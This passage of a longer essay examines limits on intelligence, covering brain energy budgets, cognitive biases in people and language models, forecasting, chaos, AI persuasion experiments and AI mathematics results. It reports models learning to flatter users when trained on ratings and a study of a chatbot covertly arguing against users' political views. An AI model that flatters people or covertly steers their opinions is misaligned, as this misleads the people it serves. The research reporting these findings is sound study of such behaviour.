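Large brains need a lot of energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in six species of rodents and primates, including people. In *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. A human brain therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's total. To grow from an ape-sized brain to ours, our ancestors needed another 360 kilocalories a day, which is probably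 more than a great ape could get from raw food. Herculano-Houzel supports the theory that cooking removed this limit, because cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat. If so, brains grew again once there was enough energy to support them, and extra neurons must still have been worth having. But archaeologists disagree about when people began to cook regularly.

Birth also limits brain size, since a human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. But this limit is less strict than it seems, because most of the brain's growth happens after birth.

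Hofman makes the best case for falling returns to brain size. In larger primate brains, the wiring between distant parts takes up a larger share of the space, from 9% in the pygmy marmoset to about 35% in humans. It would take up about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain. Signals also have farther to travel. Hofman estimates that processing power peaks at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the size of a human brain, and that larger brains would be less efficient.

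Machines have the same wiring problem but much faster wires. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast. A signal can therefore cross a 100-metre data centre in about 1/2,000 of the time a nerve signal takes to cross a 10-centimetre brain. Hofman's peak is a poor guide to how large a useful machine can be. It also doesn't explain why human brains stopped growing, because they are well below it.

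Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not they improve ability in physics. A mutation that made someone much better at mathematics but slightly more likely to starve would have died out. The size of our brains shows only where further growth stopped increasing the number of surviving offspring in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

### How efficient brains already are

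Jacob Cannell argues that machines have less room to improve on the brain than people assume. His essay *Brain Efficiency*, posted on LessWrong in 2022, starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and erasing bits quickly and reliably takes considerably more. Cannell adds the energy needed to send signals along the brain's wiring and concludes that the brain is close to the best that any conventional computer could do with the same energy. AI would therefore need far more power to do far more thinking, and couldn't simply invent hardware a million times more efficient.

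The conclusion depends on what counts as one operation in the brain. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives one estimate of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second on about 15 watts. That is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 50,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit. Cannell replies that a connection between neurons does something closer to an imprecise multiplication, which is equivalent to a great many one-bit operations. Other LessWrong members disputed his physics, especially the energy he attributed to wiring, because good electrical and optical cables can carry a bit much further for the same energy.

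Even if Cannell is right, his argument limits only the amount of thinking per joule, not the total. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as nearly seven million brains. His argument is also mainly about hardware, and efficient hardware can do a task very inefficiently. A person doing long multiplication uses billions of neurons to do what a pocket calculator does with a few thousand transistors. Cannell gives a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly get millions of times more out of each watt, but much less reason to doubt that it will far outperform us on tasks our brains didn't evolve to do.

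### Brains or culture

People have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but chimpanzees have never built even a hut. If the extra neurons explain the difference, a threefold increase produced language, farming and spaceflight. Herculano-Houzel suggests this is possible, because neurons work in combination and the benefit of adding more may rise steeply once a brain is already large.

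Alternatively, people may owe most of their lead to language and culture, which let each generation start with what earlier ones learned. Patel mentioned to Sutton the example of Joseph Henrich's Arctic hunters, who depended on skills that none of them could have invented alone. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but they did far better at learning from others. Brain size alone also doesn't easily explain Neanderthals. Herculano-Houzel estimates from their skulls that they had about as many neurons as we do, yet their technology changed very little for tens of thousands of years.

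But culture needs brains that can support it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to hold a conversation, and the children in the experiment were still years away from developing most human mental abilities. Most likely, somewhat larger brains made much better social learning possible, and accumulated knowledge then produced most of the gain in human ability.

On that account, we should not expect another threefold increase in size to produce a leap like the one from chimpanzees to people, because that leap included the start of cumulative culture, which can happen only once. Paul Christiano adds that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. They will therefore probably find easy improvements sooner than evolution did.

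Language models start with the benefit of human culture because they train on what people have written. A rat-level system without that training would have neither the culture nor the ability to absorb it. But millions of AI copies that pool what they learn could build their own culture much faster than people did.

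## Whether cognitive biases shrink as capability grows

The argument about flawed design also applies to judgement. AI copies that share what they learn also share their mistakes. If every copy has the same cognitive bias, a larger or faster system will reach the same wrong conclusions sooner, and may defend them better.

Suppose someone estimates a quantity many times, and the estimates are 3 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the estimates are otherwise independent, averaging *n* of them gives

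mean squared error = bias² + variance/*n* = 9 + 100/*n*

| Estimates averaged | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 109 | 19 | 10 | 9.01 |

A hundred attempts remove nearly all the random error, but no number of attempts brings the total error below 9. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Averaging up to 32 of its answers to hard science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged.

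Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A million copies with a slight tendency towards the wrong answer would almost certainly choose it.

But by the formula, a biased machine's error after 100 attempts is less than a tenth of what one person with the same bias would make in a single attempt. It would have no such advantage over a large group of people, because their random errors average out too.

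### Saving effort and learning the wrong thing

More compute should reduce biases that come from saving effort. Anchoring, in which an estimate ends up too close to a number someone has just mentioned, may be one such bias. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths explain it as a sensible use of limited time. People start from the number and adjust until further adjustment no longer seems worth the effort. If each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, about a third of the gap is left after five steps and about 1% after twenty, so a mind with enough compute to take twenty steps would show almost no anchoring.

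Knowledge can also reduce bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Anchors had no effect on its answers about facts it knew, but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the anchor was the only clue available. Confidence also matters. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Owusu and Feldman showing that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong and be swayed by one when they are unsure but accurate.

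Other biases come from a system's goals, training data or design, and more compute won't necessarily reduce them. If developers reward a model for pleasing users, a more capable model may get better at predicting what users want to hear.

### Clever people

Comparing people of different cognitive ability offers a rough test of whether better reasoning removes bias. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) ran seven studies and found that many classic biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. Smarter people were no less affected by anchors, the wording of a choice, or money they had already spent. They also showed as much myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion.

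Stanovich and West did find that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to some biases. One was denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because eight sounds like more. Another was belief bias, the habit of accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

Part of the explanation may be how psychologists run the tests. *What intelligence tests miss*, from the British Psychological Society, explains that many of these biases are independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. Suppose one group estimates the chance that a certain woman is a bank teller, and another estimates the chance that she is a bank teller and a feminist. The second group often gives the higher number, even though the second description can't be more likely than the first. Nobody in either group can see the contradiction,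 because each person sees only one question. Someone who saw both might notice it, and a more intelligent person would be more likely to. Intelligence may therefore help people apply a rule without helping them notice that they need it.

Much of this research also used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this narrow range makes any link between ability and bias harder to detect. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that tests of rationality do correlate positively with the ability to solve new problems. Even data from the full range of human ability would be weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

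The best-known evidence that clever people defend their biases better comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. For some people it was about a skin cream, and for others about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The numbers were deliberately misleading, as in this example:

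| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 25 | 80% |

The cream seems to work if you notice only that 200 is the largest number, but comparing the shares shows that people did better without it. The table in the real experiment left out those shares, and 59% of people across all versions chose the wrong answer.

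About 75% of the people in the top tenth for numerical skill got the skin cream question right, but only 57% got the gun question right. On the gun question, skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people accept a quick answer if they like it and do the harder calculation only if they don't.

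That result has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five political issues with a nationally representative American sample. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) lists two earlier studies that also failed to find more bias in numerate people, and one that may support Kahan. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but it was unclear from the data whether they were any less biased towards their own side.

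Better reasoners probably aren't more biased, but they don't seem free of bias either. If skill raises accuracy from 50% to 70% when the correct answer is welcome and from 40% to 60% when it is unwelcome, people make fewer mistakes, but the 10-point gap in favour of their own side remains.

Gustafsson and colleagues also gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to fall back on their opinions partly because the arithmetic takes effort, so a computer, which can do it easily, would have an advantage here.

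### Larger models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare small and large versions of the same system. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on sixteen questions that psychologists had used on people. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as how to interpret new evidence. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

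On the other six questions, which were about preferences, the larger models answered more like people. For example, most people who have just received $1,000 would rather have another $500 for certain than a 50% chance of another $1,000. But most people who have just received $2,000 would rather take a 50% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain. Both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so playing safe in one and gambling in the other is inconsistent. Claude 3 Opus gave typical human answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

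Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the split is what we would expect if compute reduces some biases and training creates others. Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more about statistics from their data, while training on people's ratings teaches them human preferences.

Models can even pick up a bias from a text that warns against it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the more of it the models showed in their own choices, even though the papers described it as a bias. This was probably partly because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. In another experiment, models copied people's preference for one of two equally valuable currencies, but did so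 less when it would cost them more money.

Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected such tasks. In one, the model had to end a famous quotation with a different word, and larger models were more likely to write the original ending. Google researchers later tested bigger models on eleven of the tasks. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six, and kept falling on four. As models grow, they may get better at remembering the quotation before they get better at following the instruction to change it. A decline across a few model sizes is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is permanent.

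Flattery may not shrink as capability grows. People often like to be agreed with, so training a model on their ratings can reward flattery, and extra capacity doesn't remove that incentive. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports tests of models that handle both pictures and text. Most became more likely to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion as they grew, but less likely to accept a claim because an authority had made it. Some of the apparent flattery may have been confusion about the trick questions.

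*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports more favourable results overall. Larger models generally showed less bias, though the size of the reduction depended on the type of bias. They were less swayed by vivid examples and by evidence that confirmed an existing view than by changes in how a choice was worded.

Later training can change a bias far more than size does. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. They added up to more than 100% for 14 models, by as much as 17 points on average, and to less for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

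In Cho and Koshiyama's test, most models gave success and failure probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They call this optimism, but it is better described as giving too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Someone who gives success 90% and failure 10% could be wildly optimistic and still total 100%. Turning a small Llama model from a text predictor into a chatbot moved its total from 6 points below 100% to 19 above. The same step moved a Qwen model from 16 points above to 2 above. By comparison, the larger of two GPT-5.4 models was only 3 points better than the smaller one.

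### Longer reasoning

If biases come from hasty judgement, models should show less bias when they reason for longer. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, collecting 12,350 answers from seven models on 30 business decisions. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six classic biases. Anchors moved the models' answers by about 16% of the scale on average, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce this bias or any of the other five.

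Changing a choice from gains to losses also affected the models, but in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that training against human biases may have overcorrected. The largest shift in the study was a reversal of loss aversion, which may not be an error. Kraishan notes that someone who chose the best average payoff would show the same pattern.

This is only modest evidence against Lieder and Griffiths' account. The test had just five questions per bias, and GPT-5.1 used about 120 tokens of reasoning no matter how many Kraishan allowed it. The results show that a reasoning model isn't automatically less biased, but they don't cover what happens when a model thinks for an hour.

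Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to produce this effect. In one, the model must count a couple of pieces of fruit, but the question includes irrelevant probabilities, and a model that keeps reasoning is more likely to try to use them. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. It also fell little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which were chosen because larger models did worse on them, so extra size and extra reasoning seem to cause different mistakes.

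Hägele and colleagues usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and measured how much of its error was bias, meaning the same mistake each time, and how much was variance, meaning mistakes that differed between attempts. In models that reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones.

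A model can become less erratic overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if squared bias falls from 40 to 2 and variance from 60 to 18, total error falls from 100 to 20, while the share due to variance rises from 60% to 90%. In a simple task where Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimisation program, increasing network size reduced bias much faster than variance.

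This counts against the idea that a larger mind keeps its systematic errors and loses only its random ones. But Hägele and colleagues measured bias on tasks with a clear target, such as multiple-choice questions and software tests. They also distinguish between a model that fails to meet its training goal and one whose training goal differs from what its developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce the first kind of bias, but it could make the model pursue the wrong goal more reliably. They expect the second kind to eventually account for most of the error where developers specify the goal badly.

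### Classic tests on current models

The newest models do well on many of the problems known for exposing human biases. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being ill. People often guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made almost no errors on problems of this kind.

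Irrelevant anchors barely moved the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang changed the anchor for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the model's answers moved about 95% as far as the anchor did. Jhang also cites a comparison in which GPT-5 rated a combined event as more likely than one of its parts, as in the bank teller example, in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

A model could pass these tests from memory, since the original problems and their answers have been in print for decades. But Jhang wrote new scenarios for the disease-style problems, so memory of the exact questions can't explain those results. Familiarity with the formula surely helped, though.

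A model can also fail a test because it recognises the test. Bose repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed it 83% of the time when the prompt did, sometimes after stating the right answer. It may have been imitating a typical participant.

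Imitation also complicates the results in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), where models answered as stand-ins for real people. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, the most of any model tested, while two older DeepSeek models reproduced 7 each. But because the models were supposed to answer as people would, showing a human bias may have been the correct response.

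Even so, all the models avoided one human mistake. If a light is red 70% of the time and green the rest, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red 70% of the time and green 30%, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Every model chose the better strategy, but only 30% of people did. Stanovich and West found this bias, among others, to be weaker in people with higher ability.

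### When a system can correct itself

A sufficiently capable AI might discover and correct for its own biases, as psychologists have discovered ours. It can do some of this without outside information, because some biases lead to contradictions. For example, two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. Jhang found that models' estimates exceeded this limit by 2 to 3 points less when they gave all three probabilities in one response than when they gave them separately. But a contradiction doesn't always show which answer is wrong. If a model estimates a 65% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, it can tell that the total is too high, but not which number to lower.

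Comparing estimates with each other can't reveal a perfectly consistent bias. The estimator at the start of this section, who is always about 3 units too high, could compare a thousand estimates and find no contradiction. But if the estimator learns the true answers to some earlier questions, the average error on those questions gives an estimate of the bias. Subtracting it lowers the floor on the mean squared error from 9 to 100/*k*, where *k* is the number of known answers.

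| Known answers | 0 (no correction) | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error with unlimited new attempts | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Correcting the bias using only ten known answers would make matters slightly worse on average. With 10,000, the bias almost disappears, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. A system can therefore remove a bias without understanding its source if it gets frequent, reliable feedback. If it rarely learns whether it was right, it has to rely on arguments that may share the same bias.

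Telling a model about its bias helps less. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to compensate, which removed only about a third of its error. Such a warning indicates which way to adjust but not by how much, and it could worsen the estimates of a model whose probabilities were already too low. Bini and colleagues got a modest improvement by telling models to think like rational investors. Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in a question before answering, and anchoring fell by about a tenth, though the drop could have been due to chance.

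Asking for several opinions doesn't reliably help either. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates instead of one. In one test, the question had already revealed what happened, so the right probability was 100%. Giving five estimates increased the average error by about 11 points for gpt-oss-120B and reduced it by 4 for Sonnet 5.5. Consulting different models may not help either, as Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of capable models become more alike. If the models all make the same mistake, a majority vote among them is no more accurate than one model's answer.

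A bias that serves a system's goals is a different problem, because the system may recognise it and have no reason to change. A model trained to win approval could explain why flattery misleads people and still flatter them. To correct this, someone would have to change what the training rewards.

Developers have better tools for finding and correcting biases in AI than psychologists have for people. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one word, and be sure that it remembers none of the earlier attempts. Once they train out a bias, every new copy has the correction. An AI that helps design its successor could use the same method, but it would need tests that its own bias hadn't shaped. For example, if it mistakes confidence for accuracy when grading answers, its successor will learn to sound confident.

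## How far better reasoning helps in different kinds of task

How much extra intelligence helps depends heavily on the task, and even a reasoner with no biases would still make mistakes. If you roll a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors, any opponent will win about a third of the games, so a superintelligence would do no better than a small child. If you choose in your head, you will probably fall into patterns, and a program that has learned them can win more often.

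### Error that no reasoner can avoid

Forecasting contests offer a simple way to measure irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible predictor. A forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, and the contest scores the squared distance between *q* and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the event's chance is *p*, given all the available evidence, the expected score is

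p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Better reasoning can shrink only the second term. For an event with a 70% chance, the scores are:

| Forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A perfect reasoner scores 0.21, and someone whose estimate is ten percentage points off scores 0.22. A person who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the perfect reasoner.

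A score of 0.21 is the best possible only for forecasters who have the same evidence. Suppose the event is an election, and a better poll would identify the winner with 95% confidence. The best possible score then falls to about 0.05. That improvement is four times as large as the gain from replacing a blind guess with a perfect reading of the old evidence. Chollet's bound on intelligence has a similar basis. For some events, though, no poll or instrument would help. According to standard quantum physics, nothing in a radioactive atom determines when it will decay.

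### Chaos

Some systems follow exact laws and are still unpredictable. In a chaotic system, as Smith explains in Noahpinion, the tiniest error in measuring the present becomes a huge error in predicting even the near future. If the error doubles at every interval, then after *n* intervals

error = starting error × 2ⁿ

Measuring a thousand times more precisely makes the starting error a thousand times smaller. Ten doublings bring the error back to about its original size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the extra precision extends the useful forecast by only about ten doubling times.

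| Precision of measurement | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals until the forecast is useless | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, instruments a billion times more precise would extend a ten-day forecast to forty days. A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the model of the atmosphere, but couldn't change how fast the remaining error grows.

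Chaos limits forecasts of details much more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can say now whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos also limits prediction more than control. A bicycle's lean grows quickly if the rider does nothing, yet people stay upright by constantly making small corrections, without knowing where the bicycle would be in a minute if they stopped correcting. An AI that could keep nudging a chaotic system might steer it without being able to predict it far ahead. It would need sensors and some way to act, and controlling the weather might take impractically large or numerous nudges.

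### Two predictions about human limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people are already about as good as anyone can be at many important tasks. They set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*:

1. The most notable limit on human thinking is its speed.
2. Few real tasks require very fast calculation or reactions. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system.
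3. In many other tasks, chance plays such a large part that irreducible error is high, and human performance is "essentially near that limit".
4. AI will therefore far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, even though it did so at chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove them wrong. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They acknowledge that the wording is loose, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says the predictions have already been falsified or soon will be.

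The third premise claims that elections involve a lot of chance and that people's forecasts are close to the best possible. The first claim may well be true, but it doesn't imply the second. In the contest that Sotala cites, the best amateurs far outperformed everyone else, so most participants' forecasts were well short of the best possible. The predictions are about trained people, though, who have less room to improve.

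In October 2025, the best language model in ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, scored 0.081. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model had closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between that and the superforecasters' score. The institute calculated that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued.

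If superforecasters are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then almost stop improving, so AI matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Their prediction would fail if AI kept extending its lead on the same questions with the same public information. The result would be harder to interpret if AI won because it had read far more local news than any human team could. People would then have been near the best accuracy possible with the evidence they had, but not with all the evidence that existed.

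A small advantage in accuracy can also matter a lot to someone who makes many forecasts. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has little advantage when betting on a single election, but after 1,000 independent bets of equal size, they are ahead about 89% of the time, and after 10,000, almost always. An AI could therefore benefit from a small advantage by placing many bets, even though irreducible error limits how often it wins.

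### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for the same British policies. Members of the public rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a persuader. The experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics.

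| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points on their own, so AI was more than 50% more effective. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the skill of each of 275 people separately, and none ranked above the AI.

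Most of the AI's lead apparently came from giving people more information in the same conversation, as the last row suggests. A typical debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, because people were held back by their speed even in a task that doesn't look like a test of reactions. It counts against the second, because people were not near the limit of what anyone can achieve in a typed conversation. But typing faster can't keep making someone more persuasive forever, because the other person still has to read everything.

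The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people could donate a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. These results don't show whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to ruin themselves, and researchers could hardly run that experiment.

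A persuader also needs an opportunity. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After everyone had a month to get used to it, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to bring up the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

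Velez and colleagues estimated how each method would change votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject, although its users held over 92,000 conversations. Velez and colleagues eventually added economic news and suggested questions to steer people towards it, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. This lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference between the two methods. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert method had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If it had no effect on the people who never encountered the subject, its effect on the others was about 0.06 (0.034/0.6),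 which is still only about a sixth of 0.36, so a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

A more intelligent chatbot could probably make better remarks, but it couldn't get people to talk about basic income every day without arousing suspicion. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right when a company wants to sway its users in secret. Their conclusion is less reassuring when an AI's job is to advise someone on a decision, because that person asks for its arguments.

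### Where answers can be checked

Mathematics has none of these obstacles. A theorem follows from its axioms alone, so a mathematician needs no polls or measurements to prove it, and errors don't build up over a long proof if someone checks each step. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding one. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects unsolved problems for which a program can test any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is +1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid.

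djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure how far AI has advanced in mathematics. The method was to rank open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The results came from AI alone or from people who relied heavily on it. Counterexamples, which need only one case that breaks a rule, made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems. They made up a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI isn't succeeding mainly by finding easy exceptions.

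The ranking favours problems that are famous and easy to state, which aren't necessarily the most important or the hardest. At 32 problems every six months, the top 100 would also run out in under two years, so the pace can't last on a fixed list. A list of open problems leaves out the work of deciding what to ask. The number theorist Frank Calegari makes this point about the Langlands program, a huge network of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), he writes that even solving every problem in the program would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry.

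AI's success within mathematics is uneven too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026, a success rate of roughly 9%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the proofs within days. A complete proof that a computer could check accompanied 42% of the results.

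A later attempt may solve a problem that an earlier one did not. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the centre line of a strip. The October release proved that they all lie in the middle three-quarters of the strip, which was already a major advance. According to djbinder, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later, working with internal Claude models.

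Proving theorems doesn't immediately give anyone much power over the world. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he expects some uses to follow once people or AI systems understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

### The need for experiments

Outside mathematics, a lack of facts soon limits what reasoning can do. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, describes human knowledge as "a thin scatter of facts" and reasoning as what fills the space between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, that space is smooth and people can check the answers, so he thinks AI's abilities there are close to godlike. Most of what matters involves complex systems, where the space is less smooth. He argues that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps faster,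 but "it doesn't produce new facts".

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of searching. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet closer to the Sun that he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the oddity. Reasoning can therefore lead to new facts, but astronomers needed telescopes to find out which of Le Verrier's planets was real.

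Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain microbe. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the chemicals can be mixed without affecting each other, a researcher can find the right one in ten tests by testing half of them together, discarding the half without the right one, and repeating. The researcher can also run all ten tests at once by numbering the chemicals in binary and making one mixture for each of the ten digits, containing every chemical with a 1 in that position. The mixtures that kill the microbe show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1s.

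A good plan therefore cuts 500 tests to ten, but no plan can do much better, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possibilities. Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests themselves, and finding out whether a drug prevents dementia may take many years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tightest limits where experiments affect people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself board games in hours, with driverless cars, which took over two decades. The cars also improved by repeatedly collecting experience and learning from it, but safety concerns limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments with medicines or economic policy.

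The need for experiments usually delays what an AI learns rather than preventing it. But it can limit what the AI learns when nobody will permit the experiment, or when there is only one case to learn from, as when a country considers a policy that no similar country has tried.

### Limits from physics and logic

Some limits apply to every machine, whatever its design:

- No signal travels faster than light. Even when Mars is closest, a machine on Earth has to wait about six minutes for a reply from there.
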